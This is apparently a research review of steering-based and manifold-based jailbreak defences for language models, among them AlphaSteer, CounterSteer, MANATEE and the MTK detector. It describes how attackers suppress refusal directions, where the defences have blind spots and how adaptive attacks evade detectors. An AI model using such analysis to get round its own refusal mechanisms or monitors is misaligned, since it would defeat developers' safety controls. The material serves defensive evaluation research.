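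For example, suppose activations are one-dimensional and natural ones occur only at −1, where the model refuses, and at 1, where it complies. Someone steers a refusing activation from −1 to 1.4, beyond any natural activation. If the random noise is 0.2, the mixture is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is much more likely to have come from 1 than from −1, so the network's predictions move the activation to 1. The correction removes the overshoot and leaves a natural activation on which the model complies.

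More noise allows a bigger correction but preserves less of the original activation. Even without steering, adding noise and removing it slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. The loss could matter for safety, because noise of equal strength in every direction can obscure features that vary little, like the beak in Haldar and colleagues' example.

The learned manifold is also only approximate. By one measure of distance, a set of activations generated by the diffusion model was 5.9 from a set of real Llama 8B activations, while two sets of real ones were 2.6 apart. The diffusion model treats each token separately, so it can't detect activations that are natural individually but don't belong together in a sequence.

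Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 autoencoder directions, three personality traits and positive sentiment. They scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At equal fluency, the correction raised the strength score for the "evil" persona vector from 2 to 3. They did not report testing the correction against an attacker, so we don't know whether it makes a steered model more robust.

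### Sharp and flat directions

Another way to clean up a steering vector is to remove the directions in which the model's output is unstable. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start from a loss that is low when the model's first word signals the intended behaviour. For refusal, that word is "I", as in "I can't help with that". They calculate how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. Curvature is low in flat directions and high in sharp ones, where a small change can have a large and erratic effect.

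Their correction subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. For example, if the curvature is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the curvature along the steering vector (0.2, 1) is (100 × 0.04 + 1 × 1)/1.04, or about 4.8, even though the first coordinate contributes only about 4 per cent of the squared length. Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 1), which has a curvature of 1, points almost the same way as the original vector and is nearly as long.

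In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sharp directions made up 1 to 5 per cent of a steering vector's squared length, and removing them typically cut its curvature by a factor of four. Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone, for four behaviours at three layers of each model. In all 36 cases, it pushed more inputs away from the intended behaviour than towards it. The share pushed away was only 53 per cent in the weakest case, but close to 100 per cent for refusal in Llama at all three layers. Vectors with the sharp part removed did better than the originals in all 25 comparisons on longer text.

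In a jailbreaking experiment, Azizi and colleagues found that sharp directions disrupted control whichever way the steering vector pointed. Removing them from the vector should therefore help an attacker who reverses a refusal vector to suppress refusal, as well as a developer who uses it to strengthen refusal.

Attackers and developers may not benefit equally from better control over steering. An attacker with access to activations already succeeds most of the time with crude steering and may need only one usable answer, so better control adds fairly little. A developer who steers every conversation can gain more, because any loss of quality affects every conversation unless the steering has no effect on benign prompts, as null-space methods are designed to ensure. An attacker limited to text can't use a steering vector at all, so better control could favour the developer against that attacker,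 provided the developer uses it to strengthen refusal and not to weaken it.

Sharp directions, which strongly affect the output, are different from directions that leave the manifold of natural activations. For example, moving a weekday activation around its loop follows the manifold but changes the answer from Monday to Tuesday. Conversely, the random vectors that Korznikov and colleagues added to Llama pointed almost entirely off the manifold, yet they lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by less than 1 per cent. Later layers evidently tolerate large movements in many off-manifold directions.

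Sharp directions could still overlap with the directions that natural activations leave unused, since training on natural text does little to stabilise unused directions. Researchers could check by measuring how much of each sharp direction lies along the manifold's local tangent directions. If very little does, removing sharp directions acts partly as a manifold constraint. If a lot does, removing them also removes natural variation, some of which the model may use to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

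## Refusal steering that leaves benign prompts untouched

A developer can use steering to strengthen refusal, but adding the refusal direction to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer to avoid this by adding the direction only to the extent that an activation lies outside the span of benign activations.

### From benign activations to a steering rule

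Sheng and colleagues first record the last-token activations of about 14,000 benign prompts and make them the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H contains every direction at right angles to all of the columns, so none of the recorded activations has a component in it.

With so many benign prompts, there may be no direction exactly perpendicular to all of their activations. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculate the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions ranked by how far the benign activations extend along them, and treat the lowest 60 per cent as the null space. If those directions are the columns of U, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of an activation h that lies along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, this protects about 1,638 directions and leaves about 2,458 open to steering.

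The next step is to learn a map D from 2,000 malicious prompts. Let M be the matrix of their activations, and let R be a matrix in which every column is the refusal direction r. Here r is the mean activation on malicious prompts that the model refused minus the mean on those it answered. D minimises

‖DPM − R‖² + α‖DP‖²

The first term makes DPh close to r for malicious prompts, and the second keeps the map from overfitting. This is a regression with an exact solution, so fitting it takes about 90 seconds. While the model runs, several middle layers replace h with

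h + cDPh

where c sets the strength.

Because every column of R is the same vector r, the solution always has the form D = rwᵀ, where w is a list of weights. DPh is therefore r times the single number w · Ph. This makes AlphaSteer a linear probe combined with a fixed steering vector. The probe computes a score from the part of the activation outside the benign span, and AlphaSteer adds r in proportion to that score.

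### The guarantee and the blind spot

Suppose that activations have three coordinates, benign ones span the first two axes, and c is 1. The projection then keeps only the third coordinate. If the malicious training prompts have activations at (0.5, 0.5, 2), D must map (0, 0, 2) to r (ignoring the small effect of the second term). Any other activation is then steered along r in proportion to its third coordinate.

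| Prompt | Activation h | Ph | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign question | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | none |
| Harmful request | (0.5, 0.5, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | r |
| First rewording | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.1r |
| Second rewording | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | none |

The second rewording, like the benign question, gets no steering because DPh is zero whenever Ph is zero, whatever the prompt asks for. The guarantee that benign prompts are left untouched therefore also leaves harmful prompts unsteered when their Ph is zero.

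Raising c doesn't fix this. With c at 10, the first rewording receives all of r, but the second still receives none. A benign prompt whose third coordinate strays to 0.1 now receives half of r. Steering would push a harmful prompt with a negative third coordinate away from refusal.

With more dimensions, the blind spot is larger than the benign span. If neither the benign prompts nor the malicious training prompts have a component along a fourth axis, the second term of the regression sets the weight on that axis to zero. A harmful prompt at (0.5, 0.5, 0, 2) then receives no steering, although its activation is far from any benign one.

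### Refusals and usefulness

Sheng and colleagues applied seven published jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions, and kept both out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that each model refused and its average score on four tests of usefulness. The fixed vector is the same r, added to every prompt.

| Model | Refused: unsteered | Refused: fixed vector | Refused: AlphaSteer | Usefulness: unsteered | Usefulness: fixed vector | Usefulness: AlphaSteer |
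|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 100 | 92 | 67 | 29 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 | 100 | 97 | 78 | 20 | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 | 99 | 98 | 64 | 2 | 62 |

The fixed vector made the models nearly useless. Llama, for example, answered 92 per cent of harmless questions that sound dangerous before steering, 4 per cent with the fixed vector and 91 per cent with AlphaSteer. When Llama was instead given ordinary training on refusals with the same amount of data, it refused 69 per cent of jailbreaks and scored 57 for usefulness, both worse than with AlphaSteer.

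These results show that AlphaSteer is much more precise than the fixed vector, but not that it is harder to attack. The fixed vector stopped slightly more jailbreaks in every model. The refusal rates also depend on the judge, which counted any reply except an explicit refusal, even harmless nonsense, as a successful jailbreak. With a second judge, which checked for harmful content, the unsteered Llama's score rose from 49 to 71 and AlphaSteer's from 92 to 99. Sheng and colleagues consider that second judge too lenient.

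### Jailbreaks near the benign span

The blind spot matters if real jailbreaks fall inside it. Sheng and colleagues provide some evidence on this by varying the share of directions open to steering in Llama. The table highlights GCG, which adds odd-looking suffixes to requests, and ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as an ordinary task, such as editing a table.

| Directions open to steering | All jailbreaks refused | GCG refused | ReNeLLM refused | Usefulness |
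|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 96 | 63 | 67 |
| 30% | 92 | 97 | 96 | 67 |
| 60% (default) | 92 | 97 | 100 | 67 |
| 90% | 98 | 99 | 100 | 63 |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 100 | 42 |

When the protected span grew from 40 to 90 per cent of directions, refusals of ReNeLLM fell by 37 points, but refusals of GCG fell by only one. ReNeLLM's requests look like ordinary work, so their activations probably lie mostly inside the protected span, whereas GCG's odd strings push activations out of it. The default setting avoids most of the loss, so the weakness seems small for these attacks.

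The refusal rate also depends on steering strength. Against fluent suffixes written by another language model, a strength of 0.1 was enough for Llama to refuse 99 per cent of requests. Two attacks that scramble the text of a request required much stronger steering. Llama refused 0 and 2 per cent of these requests at a strength of 0.4, and 84 and 99 per cent at the default of 0.5, so the default leaves little margin. The scrambled requests may resemble the first rewording in the example, with only a small component that the probe can detect.

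Activations from benign prompts don't lie entirely in the span either. Depending on the layer, the span contained between 96 and 99 per cent of the squared length of benign test activations. AlphaSteer therefore has to separate harmful from harmless prompts using what may be a small part of the activation.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this separation independently in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They generated 19 harmful variants of each prompt (mostly paraphrases, translations and spelling changes) and 10 benign neighbours that kept either the original's structure or its most alarming words. The table compares AlphaSteer with a refusal direction added to every prompt.

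| Model | Harmful refused: unsteered | Harmful refused: AlphaSteer | Harmful refused: fixed direction | Benign answered: unsteered | Benign answered: AlphaSteer | Benign answered: fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 93 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 73 | 90 | 99 | 96 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 66 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 28 |

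AlphaSteer was again far more selective than the fixed direction, but less so than in the original experiments. In Llama it blocked about a quarter of the benign neighbours, mainly those with the same structure as a harmful prompt. In Gemma it missed about a third of the harmful prompts, even though nobody had designed the variants to defeat it.

A cautious steering strength probably doesn't fully explain these misses. In Mistral and Gemma, where AlphaSteer missed the most, it also lowered scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, by about 10 points. Stronger steering would probably have lowered them further. The missed prompts may have activations near the benign span, or along directions that the malicious training prompts didn't cover. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

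Steering can also be selective without the null-space constraint. With AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength using a harmfulness signal, Gemma refused 88 per cent of harmful prompts and still answered 87 per cent of benign neighbours. In Mistral, AdaSteer did slightly better than AlphaSteer on both measures.

### Attackers who know about the projection

Sheng and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on Llama, using GCG for 200 steps with full access to the defended model. The model refused 57.5 per cent of the attacks without steering, 79.5 per cent with the fixed vector and 95.5 per cent with AlphaSteer. Both defences use the same refusal direction, so this comes close to a direct test of the constraint, and the model refused more attacks with the constrained version, AlphaSteer.

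The attack was fairly weak, though, since it did no better against the unsteered model than ready-made GCG prompts did in the main experiment. The test also didn't match the two defences for usefulness. Sheng and colleagues credit AlphaSteer's success to the more complex geometry an attacker has to overcome. A simpler possibility is that GCG's odd strings push activations out of the benign span, which raises the probe's score and so strengthens the steering. An attack that searched for fluent rewordings would test the blind spot better.

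*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same projection to models that take both images and text. Its method, NullSteer, defends against attackers who alter an image's pixels so that the model answers harmful requests. In MiniGPT-4, with changes of up to 64/255 per pixel, attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without a defence. NullSteer cut this to 13.6 per cent for an attacker who ignored the defence and 19.3 per cent for one with full knowledge of the steering vectors and strengths.

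ASTRA, a steering method without the projection, left the model about equally useful but let through more jailbreaks at every size of pixel change. However, ASTRA also builds its steering vectors differently, so the projection may not have caused the difference.

NullSteer's protected span is probably much smaller than AlphaSteer's. Zhu and colleagues found that usefulness stopped improving at about eight benign activations, which can span at most eight of the thousands of possible directions. A harmful input is unlikely to fall into such a small span by accident, so NullSteer's good results are weak evidence about the blind spot in AlphaSteer.

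### A vector that is always on

Unconstrained steering can also withstand adaptive attacks. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses it to defend AI agents that read emails and web pages against prompt injection. The steering direction is the difference between a model's mean activations when it followed an injected instruction and when it didn't. CounterSteer subtracts this direction from the activation of every token that comes from a tool, then restores the activation's original length, which is the only step that keeps the result close to natural activations.

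CounterSteer leaves the user's own prompt untouched because the software already records which tokens came from a tool. In AlphaSteer, the decision to steer depends on the activation, and an attacker may be able to influence that decision. CounterSteer applies the same steering strength to every tool result, so there is no such decision to influence.

An adaptive attacker that kept rewriting its injections succeeded 67 per cent of the time against an undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 per cent of the time against the same model with CounterSteer. CounterSteer also reduced the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-30B from 73 to 19 per cent. Both models kept more than 90 per cent of their performance on ordinary tasks. When Russinovich gave a gradient-based attacker the exact steering vector, the attacker compromised 2 of 52 episodes.

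CounterSteer also misses some kinds of attack. A search over different wordings got the agent to take an action of the attacker's choice in 3 of 18 cases and to change a detail of a legitimate action in 13 of 18. The most successful wordings were mild corrections, whereas the vector came largely from instructions that claimed authority. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, so these rates aren't comparable with AlphaSteer's. But they suggest that a defense without the manifold constraint can still be evaded, because a vector learned from one style of attack can miss another.

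### Several directions for refusal

AlphaSteer also relies on a single vector being enough to make a model refuse. Arditi and colleagues found evidence that one direction controls refusal, but later work has found several.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusal when added and prevent it when removed. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every sum

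a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

where the b's are perpendicular directions and the a's are weights of zero or more. With two directions, this is a quarter of a plane. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the least effective directions became weaker as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for pairs in which removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. They found several independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together suppressed refusal more often than removing the standard refusal direction. Suffixes optimised to suppress one of these directions jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time, so an attacker limited to text can affect at least one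 of them.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of professional advice and of requests too vague to answer. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet adding any one of them to Gemma-2-9B made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

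By contrast, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81 per cent. Removing a single direction could reverse more refusals in other models, up to 74 per cent in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have their own components.

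This suggests that the choice of r isn't critical for AlphaSteer, since almost any refusal direction works when added strongly enough. The score that sets the strength is a more likely weak point, because a single list of weights has to detect every kind of harmful request, and different kinds may leave the benign span in different directions.

One vector may still not be enough to stop an adaptive attacker. In the GCG test on Llama, about a fifth of attacks succeeded even though the fixed vector was applied to every prompt. Those attacks may have suppressed other refusal components that the vector doesn't restore. A defence that injected several independent directions might stop more attacks.

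### Varied refusals in training

Refusal may concentrate in a few directions because of how developers train it. Labunets (2026) notes in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that refusals in training examples often begin the same way, for instance with "I'm sorry". If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the activations of very different harmful prompts in similar directions.

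Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, he proves that

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank is about 1.4 if 70 per cent of refusals begin with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common. The later steps of training can distort this pattern before it reaches the activations, so varied openings may not spread refusal over more directions. In experiments on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank in the activations, and removing a single vector suppressed refusal less effectively.

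This could be a simple way to harden a model, but the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack. An attacker who can edit activations could remove several directions instead of one, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Spreading refusal over more directions might also make it harder for a defence such as AlphaSteer to induce refusal with one vector. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that this drawback would be small, but a model trained on varied refusals could behave differently from the models they tested.

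## Defences that project back to benign activations or measure distance from them

When an activation falls outside the benign span, AlphaSteer adds a refusal direction. A defence could instead move the activation back towards benign ones, or block any prompt whose activations are too far from them. Image researchers were the first to try moving inputs back, which they call purification, and several of their early defences were much weaker than they first seemed.

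### Purifying images

PixelDefend, from 2018, uses a generative model to look for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, and classifies that image instead. *Defense-GAN* (2018) uses an image generator G and classifies the closest image to the input x that G can produce:

purified image = G(z*), where z* is the latent code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

No formula gives z*, so Defense-GAN searches for it by gradient descent from several random starting points. This loop made gradient-based attacks difficult, as its designers expected, but a defence can hide the gradient without making the classifier more robust.

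Suppose a purifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. As a pixel moves from 0.46 to 0.54, the purified value stays at 0.5, so the derivative is zero and an attack that follows derivatives gets no guidance. But raising the pixel to 0.56 changes the purified value to 0.6, so the attacker can still change what the classifier receives.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found hidden gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from one conference. They defeated six completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. A purified image usually looks much like the original, so they calculated gradients as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

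A search for adversarial examples among the images of handwritten digits produced by Defense-GAN's own generator always succeeded. The changes were on average about one and a half times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, because they already lie on the estimated manifold, so it would not stop the attack. The real Defense-GAN resisted them only because its projection was inexact and moved them elsewhere. A second attack, which used the approximation, still cut its accuracy to 55 per cent. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore came from errors in the projection and not from the manifold constraint.

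### Why diffusion purifiers looked stronger

Newer purifiers use diffusion models. DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to an image and removes it step by step, much as Luo and colleagues later did with steered activations. Computing an exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so the DiffPure paper used an approximation. It reported 71 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

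Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made exact gradients practical by recomputing the intermediate images instead of keeping the whole calculation in memory. Under the resulting attacks, accuracy fell to 43 per cent for DiffPure, 35 per cent for another diffusion purifier, and only 6 per cent for a purifier built on a different type of generative model. DiffPure offers some protection, since attacks usually reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, but the original test overstated it.

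In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added random noise to images and recorded how each pixel of the purified image responded. If purifiers reversed perturbations, most pixels would keep the values they had without the noise. More often, a pixel's value shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered it. Purification therefore seems mostly to smooth or redirect a perturbation, and only rarely to restore the original image. Random noise is a limited test because an attacker looks for the perturbations that survive purification.

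They also explain why the approximation from 2018 works poorly on many diffusion purifiers. The approximation computes gradients as if the defence did nothing to its input. This gives a usable gradient for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which return something close to their input, but a misleading one for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded when they could change each pixel by 4/255. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier in front of it. The second and third attacks used a simplified diffusion purifier as a substitute, and the third also calculated gradients through it.

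| Purifier | Attack that ignores purification | Approximate gradient | Gradient through the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31 | 78 | 94 |
| JPEG compression | 19 | 54 | 82 |
| DiffPure | 6 | 16 | 64 |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5 | 16 | 58 |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6 | 64 | 91 |

An evaluator using the approximation would conclude that DiffPure stops 84 per cent of attacks, but most attacks succeed with a better gradient. The approximation worked much better against SSNI, so it doesn't fail on every diffusion purifier.

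Researchers still use the approximation to test new purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66 per cent under attacks that use it. The PurSAMERE purifier can move an image only two or three times as far as the attacker can, so the approximation may work better for it than for DiffPure. An attack with exact gradients would show whether its accuracy stays at 66 per cent.

### Purifying activations

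*MANATEE* (2026) applies purification to the hidden states of language models. It learns the score function of benign hidden states, which is the gradient of their log probability density and points towards regions where they are more common. A diffusion process then uses the score to move anomalous states towards those regions. Training requires no harmful examples.

A score can respect the manifold without anyone estimating tangent directions. For example, suppose the coordinates of benign activations are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation σ of 10 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. Each component of the score is −x/σ², so at the point (5, 0.5) the score is (−0.05, −50). The correction therefore pushes the activation strongly towards the manifold and barely moves it along the manifold.

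A harmful prompt's activation at (5, 0) would therefore barely move. AlphaSteer has the same weakness, but a density model, unlike AlphaSteer, can detect empty regions inside the benign span.

Purifying a jailbreak also differs from purifying an image. Purifying an altered photograph of a cat should return something close to the original photograph. The original of a jailbreak is usually a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse. Benign training data contain no such requests, so the correction moves the activation towards those of prompts that the model answers. Whether the answer is harmful then depends on how much of the request survives.

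The abstract reports that, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, MANATEE cut attack success by up to 100 per cent on certain datasets while preserving usefulness. The 100 per cent figure is a best case, and the abstract mentions no adaptive attack. DiffPure also did well until researchers attacked it with better gradients. MANATEE might hold up better against an attacker limited to text, who can't make small continuous changes, but the reported results don't show that.

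### Following a prompt's neighbours through the layers

A detector can block suspicious prompts without changing activations. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track which known prompts a new prompt resembles at each layer. Their method, MTK, starts with a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts and stores each one's last-token activation at every layer. The bank contains no jailbreaks, and a quarter of its benign prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

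For each new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 references at each layer by their distance from the prompt's activation. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign references. If the ten closest references are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 30 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the benign ranks start at 31 and the average is at least 35.5.

A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 averages, which Zhang and colleagues call the prompt's trajectory. They fit an isolation forest to the trajectories of benign prompts. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to any example it can separate from the rest in a few splits. MTK blocks a prompt if its score exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues usually set so that MTK blocks 5 per cent of benign prompts.

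MTK detects prompts that are closer to malicious references than benign prompts usually are. This isn't strictly a measure of distance from the benign manifold, so MTK can miss activations that are merely unnatural. Suppose a strange prompt produces an activation 100 units from its ten nearest benign references and 101 units from the nearest malicious one. The activation is far from both groups, but its average rank is 5.5, the same as for an ordinary question.

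The method relies on jailbreaks taking an unusual path through the network. Zhang and colleagues plotted this path for AutoDAN, an attack that generates readable jailbreak prompts. In Llama-2, the activations were close to malicious references around layers 16 to 20 and drifted towards benign ones after about layer 22. For some prompts, the activations moved back and forth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to competition between the harmful request and the text wrapped around it.

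A successful jailbreak may therefore look ordinary by the last layers, but MTK can also use the path its activations took through earlier layers. In tests on two models, the deeper half of the layers was more informative than the shallower half, and using all layers worked best.

### Ten attacks that ignored the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten existing jailbreak methods. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. MTK averaged 0.94 and had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. The next best detector, which uses a second language model to judge each prompt, averaged about 0.85.

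MTK scored slightly lower on prompts that use persuasion (0.91 on average) than on GCG's odd suffixes (0.96). Natural wording thus makes detection somewhat harder, but none of the ten methods defeated MTK, whose lowest single score was 0.84.

The test jailbreaks and some of MTK's malicious references came from AdvBench, so some of the same underlying requests may appear in both. Any overlap probably didn't inflate the results much. When Zhang and colleagues took malicious references only from other datasets, MTK did about as well as with AdvBench references alone.

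False alarms, where the defence blocks a benign prompt, are a bigger practical problem. The table shows the share of GCG jailbreaks that MTK detected at different false-alarm rates.

| Benign prompts blocked | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks detected | 19% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

At the 5 per cent setting, a service that handles a million benign prompts a day would block 50,000 of them. If it could tolerate only 1,000, MTK would miss four out of five of these jailbreaks. MTK wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But these requests came from the same benchmark as a quarter of MTK's benign references, and Zhang and colleagues excluded any that the model refused.

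### Measuring success and evasion together

An attacker who faces a detector has to get a harmful answer and also avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a joint rate:

joint rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

HiddenDetect compares activations with a refusal direction. An adaptive attack against it on Llama-2 produced a harmful answer in 81 per cent of attempts, and in 78 per cent of attempts the attack also evaded the detector. The detector therefore caught about 4 per cent of the successful attacks (1 − 0.78/0.81).

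The formula assumes that successful and failed jailbreaks are equally likely to escape detection, unless researchers measure detection only on the successful ones. If 72 of 100 attempts succeed and 24 escape detection, the formula gives an estimate of 17 that do both. The true number could be anywhere from 0 to 24.

Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK and four earlier detectors, using a version of GCG adapted to each one. Among the earlier detectors, SaP checks whether an activation lies within a learned safe region, HSF applies a trained harm probe to the last layer, and GradSafe examines gradients. The table gives the results as percentages.

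| Detector | Llama-2: success | Llama-2: detected | Llama-2: joint | Vicuna: success | Vicuna: detected | Vicuna: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81 | 4 | 78 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| SaP | 62 | 0 | 62 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| HSF | 67 | 28 | 48 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 57 | 12 | 50 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| MTK | 72 | 76 | 17 | 88 | 85 | 13 |

MTK did far better on both models than the four earlier detectors, whose joint rates averaged 60 per cent on Llama-2 and 88 per cent on Vicuna.

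Zhang and colleagues also report an average joint rate of 0.07 for MTK and 0.74 for the earlier detectors, but the two averages aren't comparable. The 0.74 averages results from the strongest attack on each earlier detector in both models. The 0.07 (0.08 when calculated from the table's own entries) averages 27 settings on Llama-2, from three attacks with nine weights on evasion each.

Many of those settings produce weak attacks. In seven of them, MTK detected every prompt, but at most 5 per cent of the prompts would have worked even without a detector. Excluding these seven settings lowers MTK's average detection rate from 85 to 80 per cent and raises the joint rate to about 0.1. A real attacker would choose the best setting, which had a joint rate of 0.19.

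### A strong detector or a weak attack

A joint rate of 0.19 is still low, but ranks hide gradients as rounding does. Moving an activation slightly usually leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, and so every rank stays the same. The attacks therefore had to minimise smooth substitutes for the ranks, and MTK may have resisted them partly because those substitutes were poor.

The results show signs of this. An attack that works should be detected less often as it puts more weight on evasion. With one substitute, detection instead rose from 75 to 100 per cent as the weight increased. With another, it moved between 71 and 95 per cent without a clear trend. With the third, detection fell to 29 per cent at the highest weight, but only 21 per cent of the prompts then produced harmful answers.

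Athalye and colleagues list similar warning signs for image defences, such as an attack that doesn't improve when it is allowed larger changes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that even a defence with none of these five signs may be hiding its gradients.

A close precedent for MTK is an image detector that also used nearest neighbours at every layer. It used the distances to an image's neighbours to estimate the local intrinsic dimension around it, which tended to be higher for adversarial examples. Its designers tried an adaptive attack that never succeeded, but Athalye and colleagues found that this was because the attack's gradients were misleading. Adversarial examples that fooled the classifier with high confidence, made without considering the detector, cut accuracy to 2 per cent. The detector accepted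 97 per cent of them as natural, almost the same share as for unaltered images.

MTK passed a test that this detector failed, catching most jailbreaks from ten attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Its adaptive tests are less convincing because they all modified GCG, and Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable. They recommend searches that work directly with text, including reinforcement learning and human testers. Their competition had more than 500 participants, who collectively defeated every defence they faced. Using ranks would not hinder text-based searches in the same way, since they don't need gradients. Gradient attacks can still be effective, though. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96 per cent of the time with gradients and 98 per cent with reinforcement learning.

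Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could defeat MTK by keeping a jailbreak's activations within benign neighbourhoods at every layer. Nobody has shown that a prompt can do this and still get a harmful answer. A request that seems ordinary from its first words might come closer to doing so than one with an odd suffix, but the adaptive tests didn't include any requests of the first kind.

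Even a stronger attack on MTK alone wouldn't show how much the neighbourhood structure contributes to its robustness. To test this, researchers could build a second detector with the same reference bank and layers, but with smooth distances in place of ranks, and attack both with text-based searches. If both resisted equally well, the robustness would probably come from the neighbourhood structure, whereas if only MTK resisted, it would come from the ranks.

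## Erasing a concept along the manifold

A detector such as MTK blocks a prompt when its activations look suspicious, whereas concept erasure edits the activations to remove an attribute. A company might erase gender from the activations of a model that sorts job applications, or nudity from those of an image generator. An attacker then tries to recover the attribute.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

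The simplest erasers protect against linear probes. INLP trains a linear probe for the attribute, removes the direction the probe relies on from every activation, and repeats this with new probes. LEACE needs only one projection to give the groups defined by the attribute the same mean activation. A linear probe trained in the usual way then can't use the activation to predict the attribute, so it always gives the more common answer.

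Two groups can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose one coordinate is always −1 or 1 in group A and −2 or 2 in group B, with a mean of zero in both. LEACE then has nothing to remove, but a nonlinear probe can square the coordinate and get 1 for group A and 4 for group B.

Avitan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they erased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from Llama-3.2-3B. After LEACE, a small neural network still classified 89.6 per cent of test examples correctly. When they also removed the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most, accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent, the same as always giving the more common answer.

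Groups with equal means and variances can still differ in other ways. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore try to make the whole distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the distance between two groups as

distance² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The similarity of two activations is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In the example, with similarity exp(−(x − y)²/2), the formula gives 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.45, although the means are equal. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

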